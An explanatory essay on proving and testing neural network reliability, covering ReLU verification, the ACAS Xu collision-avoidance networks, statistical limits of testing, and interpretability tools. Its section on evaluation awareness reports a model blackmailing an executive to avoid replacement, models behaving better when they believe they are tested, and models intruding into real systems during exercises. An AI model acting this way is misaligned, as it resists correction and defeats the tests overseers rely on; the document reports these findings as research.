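A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried, while crash records and forecast scores cover only situations that have already come up. People can prove things about a trained network because its weights stop changing when training ends. The network is then a fixed mathematical function built from multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations. People can calculate limits on the function's outputs even if nobody can explain the function.

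The one-neuron benefit network was easy to check because its worst case was obvious. Networks with several layers need a more systematic method.

### Two units, four cases

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive (the unit is then "active") and 0 otherwise. Take a small network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both between 0 and 1:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

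Suppose the specification is that *y* must never exceed 1. The quickest check works out the range of each unit separately. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first unit outputs at most 1. The second unit also outputs at most 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The first unit outputs 1 only when *x*₂ is 0, and the second only when *x*₂ is 1, so they can never both output 1 on the same input.

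A more careful check splits the problem according to which units are active. In each case *y* follows a simple formula whose largest value is easy to find:

| First unit | Second unit | Formula for *y* | *y* is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 |
| inactive | active | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | 1 |
| active | active | 2*x*₁ − 1 | 1 |

So *y* never exceeds 1. This covers infinitely many inputs, which no number of tests could do.

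Each added unit can double the number of cases, because it can be active or inactive in every existing case. Ten units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 units give up to 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. A good method skips most of them. In the example, once the first unit is inactive, the simple ranges already show that *y* is at most 1, so the method doesn't need to split on the second unit.

No known method can skip enough cases to check every ReLU network quickly. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking these networks is NP-complete. It showed how to turn any logic puzzle of a certain standard type into a network, so a method that checked every network quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method does.

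### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had used a computer to weigh the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts, and had stored the resulting decisions in a large table. The table covers combinations of seven facts about an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are too close in height, and the previous advice. For each combination, it lists a score for each of five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

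The table took up more than 2 GB, which was a concern because certified aircraft computers have limited memory. So engineers trained 45 networks to reproduce it, one for each combination of five possible previous pieces of advice and nine time values. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and together they need less than 3 MB.

Few trained systems come with such a complete set of right answers. But the networks also produce outputs for situations that fall between the table's entries. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot rule out a dangerous output somewhere in between. They instead tried to prove ten properties:

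| | Situation | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other aircraft far away and much slower | Score for "clear" stays under a set limit | Proved for 41 of 45 networks, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| 3 | Straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
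| 4 | Straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Never "clear" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| 5 | Near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved |
| 6 | Far enough away | "Clear" | Proved |
| 7 | Large difference in height | Never a strong turn | No answer |
| 8 | Large difference in height, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear" or "weak left" | False |
| 9 | Nearby, previous advice "weak right" | "Strong left" | Proved |
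| 10 | Far away, previous advice "strong left" | "Clear" | Proved |

Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network. All ten apply only within exact numerical limits. Property 3, for example, covers cases where the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about three and a half degrees of straight ahead, and both aircraft are flying fast.

The program Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input within the limits whose output breaks the property. If it rules out every such input, the property holds. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities. The simplex method alone cannot handle the bend in a ReLU, so Reluplex treats a unit's input and output as separate numbers that may temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then adjusts them until they satisfy the rule, and splits the unit into active and inactive cases only if five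 repairs have failed. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, which often shows whether the unit is active. Often, after Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the rest did not need splitting.

A broken property did not always mean a bad network. Katz and colleagues report that the failures of property 2 were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The failure of property 8 was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also shown, and it required retraining. For properties 3 and 4, the team left out three networks from the start, which required someone who knew the subject well enough to notice the exception. Those three handle encounters in which the aircraft will stay safely separated in height for at least a minute, so "clear" is probably reasonable there.

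These checks have become far faster. Reluplex needed about 50 hours to prove property 6. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a program called nnenum proved it in under five seconds in a contest between verification tools. The organisers applied properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the others to one each, for a total of 186 checks, with about two minutes allowed for each. Three tools completed them all. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took roughly six to nine seconds per check, including about six seconds to start up. Some of the speedup comes from better hardware. The tools also showed that property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time, is false, so the network tested can advise a strong turn that the difference in height makes unnecessary.

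None of the ten properties guarantees that aircraft following the advice will not collide. Proving that would require reasoning about how aircraft move and how pilots or autopilots respond as well. The properties also leave much of the table unchecked, and engineers have since designed safety nets that fall back on parts of the table.

### What the tools could and could not solve in 2025

Researchers have held the competition every year since 2020, most recently in Lisbon, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the 2025 round, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. For many of the properties, the tools had to check whether small changes to a picture could change the network's answer. For others, they had to check whether a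 controller would keep a machine within safe limits, whether a network's predictions for a power grid could badly violate the grid's physical constraints, or whether a larger input would always give a larger output.

The strongest tools now combine splitting with a way to get bounds that takes less computation. They replace the bend in each ReLU with a straight line that lies above it. When *z* is between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2. In the two-unit network, adding the lines for both units gives *y* ≤ *x*₁ + 0.5, so *y* is at most 1.5. The two *x*₂ terms cancel, which makes this bound tighter than 2 even without splitting. The tools calculate bounds like these for many cases at once on graphics chips, and split further only where the bounds are still too loose.

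A tool solved a problem if it either proved the property or found a counterexample in time. These are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 100% |
| Predicting when an aircraft part will wear out | 60,000–262,000 | 100% |
| VGG16, which names objects in photos | 138 million | 100% |
| Networks that sort small pictures into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 87.5% |
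| Networks that sort small pictures into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% |

How hard a network is to check depends on more than its size. The VGG16 set had only 18 problems, and in some of them just one pixel could change, which leaves few units that might switch. The vision transformers were among the smallest image networks but the hardest to check. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply values computed from the input by each other, so fixing which ReLUs are active does not leave a simple formula. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer set, had already left out the problems that a simpler method could easily prove, and some of the rest might have been solvable with more time. But these transformers had only two or three layers and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

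Verification tools can be wrong. One set contained 50 false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, and CORA reported 18 of them as proved, while NeuralSAT reported 12. The winner found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had built the set. In the 2023 round, the same team discovered that a rival tool, Marabou, could miss counterexamples because of a fault in how it worked with another program (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, 2023).

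Computers round their results at almost every step, which causes further problems. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Reluplex did not fully account for rounding, so its results were not quite proofs in the strict sense. The organisers hope eventually to make every tool output a proof that a separate program can check, as is already possible with the proof for the seL4 kernel.

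### Staying the same near one input

The property researchers check most often is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer to every sufficiently similar input. An input counts as similar if each of its numbers is within a chosen distance δ of the corresponding number in the original. For pictures, δ might be one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Local robustness matters because changes too small for people to see can make an image network give a completely different answer.

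Katz and colleagues checked five inputs to one of the ACAS Xu networks. For three of them, they proved that changes of up to 0.1 on the network's input scale could not alter the advice. For another, they found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice, but proved that changes of up to 0.025 could not.

A robust answer may still be wrong. A network that approved everybody, for example, would be perfectly robust. After its single adjustment, the one-neuron benefit network approves the grandmother's household, which has $1,800 of income and $3,500 of savings. It would still do so if either or both amounts changed by up to $700. The lowest score in that range, at an income of $2,500 and savings of $4,200, is about 0.51, just enough for approval. The network is therefore provably robust at this household. But the written rules refuse anyone with more than $2,000 of income, so the network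 is also provably wrong for part of the range.

A proof of local robustness also covers only inputs close to the ones somebody has chosen. A proof for 200 test photographs does not apply to the next photograph a camera takes. It also usually doesn't cover the changes that matter on a road, such as snow on a sign or a view from an unusual angle, because these change many pixels a lot. Researchers can sometimes describe such changes with a few numbers and check those instead. One set of problems in the competition did this for a camera that moves or turns, but only for movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

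The standard definition also treats all mistakes alike. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, point out that mistaking a stop sign for a "no passing" sign may have mild consequences, but a driverless car that reads it as a 60 km/h limit could kill someone. Their method lets the user name the dangerous mistake and ranks the pixels by how strongly they could push the network towards it. It then looks for the largest group of top-ranked pixels that can all change by a set amount without the dangerous answer overtaking the right one. This focuses the check on the dangerous mistake, but the guarantee holds only if the other pixels don't change.

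### Nobody can write down "honest"

All these proofs begin with a requirement expressed in numbers. The requirements people care about most for a language model do not have that form. Proving that a model is always honest, for example, would require a formula that determines whether any answer to any question is honest. Even a complete list of true facts would not be enough, because an honest speaker may be mistaken. The formula would have to identify what the model takes to be true, and nobody can yet state that precisely in terms of the model's weights.

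"Harmless" is no easier to define as a property that can be proved. An explanation of which cleaning products produce poisonous gas when mixed will protect most readers, but it could help a poisoner. Whether it does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and the model's inputs don't include either. The same obstacle would apply to a chatbot made entirely of written rules.

Developers could try to get around this by having a second network judge the answers. One set of problems in the competition does this with images. A network draws a road scene with a car at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the property to be proved is that the estimate is close to the request. A proof shows only that the two networks agree, so the picture can still be wrong if the second network misjudges distances. A proof that a trained judge would rate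 every answer as harmless would have the same weakness.

A set called safeNLP is the closest the competition comes to language models. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, so one of safeNLP's two networks has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The list is shortened to 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies it. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting points. The property to be proved is that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

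The winner settled all 1,080 problems in this set, proving 433 properties and finding counterexamples to 647. The proofs don't cover a user's question if its wording falls outside the box, and many points inside the box may not match any sentence. The tools also don't check the language model that produces the numbers. Even if the system recognises the question, that doesn't guarantee a truthful answer.

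Some requirements for a language model can be stated exactly, such as never outputting a certain password. But a proof would have to cover every possible prompt, and the model would be far larger than the transformers that the tools had difficulty verifying in 2025.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A checking tool normally treats the weights as a mass of numbers. If people knew how a network gets its answers, they might be able to prove things about it with much less calculation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a very small transformer trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The 151 versions they trained were right 99.92% of the time on average.

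The simplest way to prove that accuracy is to run the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact figure but takes about 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) arithmetic operations. It was practical only for inputs of up to four numbers, because each extra number makes 64 times as many inputs possible.

The researchers then worked out how the model does the task. A transformer's attention component determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these models, attention increases steeply with the size of the number, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much as 40. The model then copies the number that received the most attention, which is nearly always the largest, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

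With this knowledge, Gross and colleagues could base a proof on sequences with at most three different numbers and assume the worst about their order. This proof took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than before, and still guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that relied more on their explanation was about 16 times shorter still, but it guaranteed only 70%.

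| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The guarantee fell because the explanation was slightly incomplete, not because the models got worse. Besides the pattern the researchers understood, the weights contain small irregularities that look like noise. These do little harm in practice because they mostly cancel out. But unless someone has shown why they cancel, a proof has to cover the case where they all shift the score towards the wrong answer. If a score includes 64 irregularities of size 0.1 with random signs, they typically add up to about 0.8, but the worst case is 6.4. In a model with more parts, the worst cases compound, and the guarantee can soon become worthless.

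A mistaken explanation of a network cannot produce a false guarantee by this method. The proof holds for any weights, so if the explanation is wrong, the calculation gives a low guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents such proofs as a way to test explanations, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a higher guarantee.

Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method in 2024 to small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Other researchers had already published explanations of how such networks work, but Wu's team could not get a useful guarantee from those alone. With a fuller explanation of their own, they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. That is encouraging for the method, but a programmer could write a correct rule for these tasks in a few lines, so the researchers knew exactly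 what to prove.

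## How much can testing establish?

When engineers can't prove that a system meets its specification, they usually run it many times and count the failures. The same statistical methods apply to a payroll program and a neural network.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of *r* failures per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*rn*), so a system with a failure rate of 3/*n* has only about a 5% chance of doing so. If a system does run for *n* hours without failing, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The same rule works for single decisions. If a benefit program decides 3,000 randomly chosen applications correctly, its error rate is probably below one in 1,000.

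Sifakis puts the failure rate that safety-critical systems must achieve at around one in 100 million hours. To show that a system meets this rate, engineers would need 300 million hours without a failure, which is about 34,000 years for one unit or 34 years for a thousand units running at once. A single failure would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of hours tested, so the test would have to run for some 170 million hours more. If the engineers corrected the fault, they would strictly speaking have to start again, because the program would be different.

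Tests with large fleets can establish more. If Waymo's cars had driven their 271.3 million driverless miles without a certain kind of crash, the rule would put the rate of such crashes below one per 90 million miles. There is roughly one death per 80 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet of this size can provide evidence even about deaths. But Waymo changed its software many times over those miles, and it was already carrying passengers during most of them.

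### Ways around the long test

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could avoid very long tests of life-critical software. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A unit that just met this target would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

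Some engineers hoped to extrapolate a program's reliability from the faults they had already corrected. In one experimental program, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

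Others proposed that three teams write the same program separately and that the aircraft follow the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. However, different programmers can make mistakes on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable programs, testing cannot show whether failures are independent. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably not reveal a shared failure.

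Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely. If a system handles one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. A computer can also quickly run millions of cases through a network that assesses applications or reads scans, but someone has to determine whether each output is right, which often takes much longer than producing it.

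They concluded that engineers must either accept a much lower standard or stop trying to demonstrate the higher one by experiment. "Neither option is very appealing," they wrote. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise found that people can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Both works were about conventional software, so people's trust in flight control programs cannot come from test results alone.

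### Evidence from how people built the program

DO-178C, the aviation standard described earlier, relies on rigorous development and sets no failure rate for software. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that this omission is intentional. The standard also gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from data such as the rate at which testers find defects, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*).

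Rigorous development can give people reason to think that their test results also hold for cases they did not try. In the three-rule benefit check, the program uses a household's income only to compare it with $2,000, so anyone who has read the code knows that incomes of $1,200 and $1,300 lead to the same result if the other facts match. A tester can check the limit with $2,000 and $2,001. A few tests of this kind, combined with a reading of the code, cover millions of households. Coverage measures such as MC/DC help testers find distinctions in the code that they have not yet tested.

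This reasoning does not produce a failure rate, and it fails if people misread the code or start from the wrong requirements. But people mostly can't use it for a trained network, because nobody can tell by inspecting the network which households it treats alike. They therefore have to rely more on test results.

Testing can sometimes establish that a network is reliable enough if a mistake would do little harm. Pai's example is a network that watches for no-entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing and warns the pilots if they are about to pass one. The pilots are also looking out for the signs, so regulators would class the loss of a warning as a minor failure. Pai divides the permitted risk among the parts of the system and the two signs that an aircraft passes on an average flight, which allows the network about two failures in 10,000 approaches to a sign. By the 3/*n* rule, testers could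 show this with 15,000 approaches and no failure, which an airline could manage.

### Choosing which cases to test

Sifakis argues that engineers have no meaningful coverage measure for trained systems. They can count how many of a network's units a set of tests has switched on, but this reveals little. In the two-unit network described earlier, testing the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) switches each unit on once and off once, but never switches both on at the same time, as (1, 0.5) does. Larger networks have far too many such combinations to test. Even if testers could try them all, Sifakis points out, nobody knows how they relate to the situations that matter for safety, such as a child stepping out from behind a van.

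He makes a similar objection to companies that advertise how many miles their cars have driven in simulation. The figure means little unless the company can show which situations those miles included. Testers would have to combine every type of junction, slip road and roundabout with different weather and different movements of the surrounding traffic, and they have no way to measure whether they have tested enough.

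Engineers usually reduce the number of tests by concentrating on the hardest cases. If software responds in time under maximum load, they assume it will also respond in time under a lighter one. Sifakis reports that AI driving programs do not reliably behave this way in simulation. A program may get through a complex intersection and then fail at a simpler one, even when the testers made the simpler case only by removing some of the other vehicles.

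Hand-written driving code can also fail in an easy case, but a programmer can check whether the number of nearby vehicles affects its decisions. When that is unknown, success in heavy traffic is only weak evidence that a system will drive well on an empty road.

These objections matter less for a record such as Waymo's. Waymo's passengers choose the trips, so common situations come up about as often in the record as in the service. The 3/*n* rule doesn't require anyone to list those situations. But the record will contain few examples of rare dangers, and it can't replace the tests a company needs to do before deploying the cars.

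### Deciding whether an output is right

To count failures, testers need a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is correct. For a controller that must keep the temperature below 24 degrees, the oracle is a comparison between two numbers. Sifakis contrasts this with a language model asked for the capital of France. To judge the answer "Paris", people have to interpret the question and know something about the world, although they can look the answer up. Two careful judges may disagree about whether an answer is fair or appropriate, and they have no reference work to consult.

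He concludes that testing language models depends on human judgement. This seems right for advice, summaries and most conversation. A welfare office that uses a language model to explain its decisions could test a thousand explanations, but someone would have to decide whether each one was accurate and clear. The conclusion is too broad for some other tasks, because a proof checker can verify a model's proof and a computer can run the code a model writes.

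An oracle can also miss failures, which makes a record look cleaner than it is. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases where its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. An AI agent first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. That search overlooked a group of transcripts, which staff noticed while assembling material for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The company discovered a fourth case in August 2026, seven months after it had happened. For the wider search described earlier, Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so the count of failures now depends partly on how reliably another trained system can recognise them.

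### Right once and right every time

Two systems can both score 97% on a test and fail in very different ways. One might always fail the same 3% of questions, which its users can learn to avoid. The other might have a 3% chance of failing any question, so its chance of getting four in a row right is only 89%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference for 18 language models from leading developers. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked the models each question several times.

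On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on every try, these five passed 86% of the groups on average. The best of them passed 92%, while another model in the study passed only 19%. Given several chances, the top five could solve every group, so they had the ability but did not apply it consistently. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

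These figures probably overstate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues wrote simple questions on which a failure would look absurd, and kept a question as the basis for a group only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries.

Developers can remove some of the inconsistency. A trained network computes the same probabilities whenever it receives exactly the same input, but a chatbot normally picks its words at random in proportion to those probabilities. If a developer turns off the random selection, the chatbot will repeat its answer to the same question, but it could still answer a variant of the question wrongly.

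The same problem affects safety tests. Levy and Perl cite work by Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes to the format of a harmful request, but not its meaning, made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time. Someone who tested only one format could easily have recorded a refusal without learning that the model would comply in another.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

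All this assumes that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to behave differently in emissions tests. The software recognised a test from signs such as how the steering wheel moved, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. Researchers later found the responsible code in the cars' engine software.

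A rule-based system can also behave differently when it is being tested, but someone has to write the rule that makes it do so. A language model may learn to do this in training without anyone intending it, because its training data include descriptions of AI tests and the situations in which it is rewarded often look like tests.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. Given one item from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test item as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People did so 92% of the time. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated safety check.

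Models sometimes behave differently when they state that they are being tested. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since a model that was going to refuse may also have been more inclined to comment on the set-up. But the difference is still a good reason not to take the lower figure as a prediction of real behaviour.

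By 2026, the problem had begun to keep evaluators from reaching conclusions. In February, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It had found no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could draw many conclusions from the results without considerably more work.

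Suppose a model passes 10,000 safety tests without a failure. The 3/*n* rule would normally put its failure rate below one in 3,300. But if the model recognised 99% of the tests and behaved unusually well in those, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the limit rises to 3%. The evaluators do not know which 100 these are, or even that there are so few.

More realistic tests should help, and developers can build them from records of real use. But models can also mistake real use for a test. In the security incidents described earlier, they kept treating real systems as simulated ones, so a model that believes it is in a test may do more harm than it otherwise would.

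### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers now combine such tests into a written argument that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several catastrophic risks, including misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The report argues that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. It also argues that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across many situations without Anthropic knowing, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. One limitation it lists is that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

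In October, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

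The doubt about the methods is the most serious of these criticisms. Suppose a set of tests would give a reassuring result 99% of the time if the risk were low, and 90% of the time if it were high. A reassuring result would multiply the odds that the risk is low by only 1.1. Researchers can find out how often tests miss a real problem by planting one deliberately, as they do in audit games.

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited weakens as models improve. Similarly, a hospital could argue that a new assistant is safe because it can't yet prescribe anything, but it would need a different argument once the assistant could prescribe.

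Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For a second review, METR had extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

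### A certificate based on sampling

Levy and Perl think regulators could replace such judgements with a numerical limit on the probability of failure. A public authority would first set the limit and decide which variations in the input a system must cope with. The developer would then have to show, by sampling, that the system stays within the limit. Inspectors wouldn't need to see the weights, and they could repeat the procedure after every update. The scheme would also force somebody to state publicly how much risk people should accept, which the laws Levy and Perl examine do not do.

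To test a network that recognises pedestrians for an emergency brake, for example, a method called RoMA takes one photograph and creates many random variations of it, such as with glare or scratches on the lens. For each variation, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these scores and uses it to estimate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause an error. A related method, gRoMA, does this for many photographs and averages the results.

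Assuming that scores follow a normal curve makes small samples seem sufficient. On that curve, an event with a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average. The most extreme of 10,000 variations will typically lie about four away, so whether the network passes depends on a part of the curve that nobody has observed. A standard check can show that the observed scores look normal, but it provides little evidence about scores that far out. Butler and Finelli warned against the same kind of extrapolation in 1993.

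Researchers have compared RoMA with exact counts for small networks such as those in ACAS Xu, and the results differed by less than 1%. That accuracy would be enough to certify a failure rate of a few percent, but Levy and Perl propose a limit of one in a billion, which is ten million times smaller than 1%.

They also use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to allow for the chance that the sampled photographs are unrepresentative. It doesn't assume a bell curve, but with their limit and 99% confidence it requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ photographs, far more than people have ever taken. Simply counting failures requires fewer photographs, but still about 4.6 billion without a single failure.

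A simpler problem is that the procedure starts only from photographs that the network already classifies correctly, so it does not count pedestrians that the network misses in the original pictures. Levy and Perl describe how a developer would certify the brake, but do not report results for a real one.

Even a perfect measurement of a network's failure rate would hold only if future inputs resembled the test sample. Suppose a network fails on one in 1,000 images with thick fog and on no others. If one test image in a million shows thick fog, the overall failure rate is one in a billion, and the network passes. On a coast where one image in 100 shows thick fog, the same network fails on one image in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often.

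Levy and Perl accept that a certificate becomes invalid once conditions move outside the certified range. They suggest adding a monitor that detects the change and brings the car to a safe stop. This could work for fog, which engineers can anticipate. It is harder to build a monitor for situations nobody has thought of, and the monitor would need testing too. Written code can also fail in new conditions, as Ariane 5 showed, but engineers can search the code for the ranges it assumes.

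The assumption is hardest to defend for a chatbot. People bring it new subjects every week, and some search for wording that makes it misbehave. The scheme does not cover such attacks, because it measures how often random variations cause a failure. The bell curve it relies on often does not fit language models, even when the variations are random typing errors. In one comparison, the estimates still came within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, but Levy and Perl concede that they cannot offer a formal guarantee without the curve.

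## What can researchers read inside a trained network?

The owner of a trained network can record every weight and, for any input, every activation (the number that a unit outputs). But these numbers have no labels, so a record that unit 2,817 output 0.43 means nothing by itself. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers stand for and how they combine to produce an answer.

### Probes

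A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. Suppose a welfare office uses a language model to answer letters, and researchers want to know whether the model distinguishes complaints from other letters. They run 1,000 letters through the model, each labelled by people as a complaint or not, and record each letter's activations at one layer as a list of numbers. The probe is a one-neuron network like the one in the benefit example, with one weight for each activation. The researchers train it on these lists to output the probability that a letter is a complaint. If the probe also classifies new letters correctly, the activations contain information about whether a letter is a complaint.

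A probe may detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. For example, it could probably detect which language a letter is in, even if the language has no effect on the model's decision. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can shift the activations in the direction of the probe's weights and see whether the decision changes. A probe also finds only what somebody has thought to label, so it is a poor way to discover something unexpected.

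### Splitting activations into features

Researchers who wanted to find concepts without choosing them in advance first looked at single neurons, but many of these seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

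Suppose two neurons have to record whether a letter mentions illness, debt or housing. Each subject could have its own pair of activations:

| Subject | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | 1 | 0 |
| Debt | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Housing | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit checks a letter for debt by multiplying the letter's two activations by the numbers in the debt row and adding the results. A letter about debt scores 1 on this check and −0.5 on the checks for illness and housing, so a positive score identifies the subject. This also works for letters that mention two subjects, whose activations are the sums of those subjects' rows. A letter that mentions all three produces activations of 0 and 0, the same as a letter that mentions none, so the scheme suits concepts that rarely occur together. A researcher who studied only the first neuron would find that it reacts to all three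 subjects.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites a layer's list of activations, *x*, as a sum of a few learned directions, called features:

*x* ≈ *x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, like a row of the table, and each *f* is the strength of that feature for this input, which is never negative. The autoencoder calculates the strengths from *x* with a layer of ReLUs. Training adjusts it to minimise

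loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the strengths, and the researchers choose its size, λ. For example, the activations (1, 0) equal 1 × illness, but also 1.5 × illness + 0.5 × debt + 0.5 × housing. Both descriptions reconstruct *x* perfectly, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which is simpler. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction, because training could otherwise shrink the strengths by making the directions longer.

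After a sparse autoencoder is trained, a person or another model examines the texts on which a feature is active and gives the feature a label, such as "debt". These labels are informed guesses. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and got scores on common quality measures similar to those for trained networks. A good score therefore does not prove that a network learned the concepts in the labels.

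### Tracing how features lead to an answer

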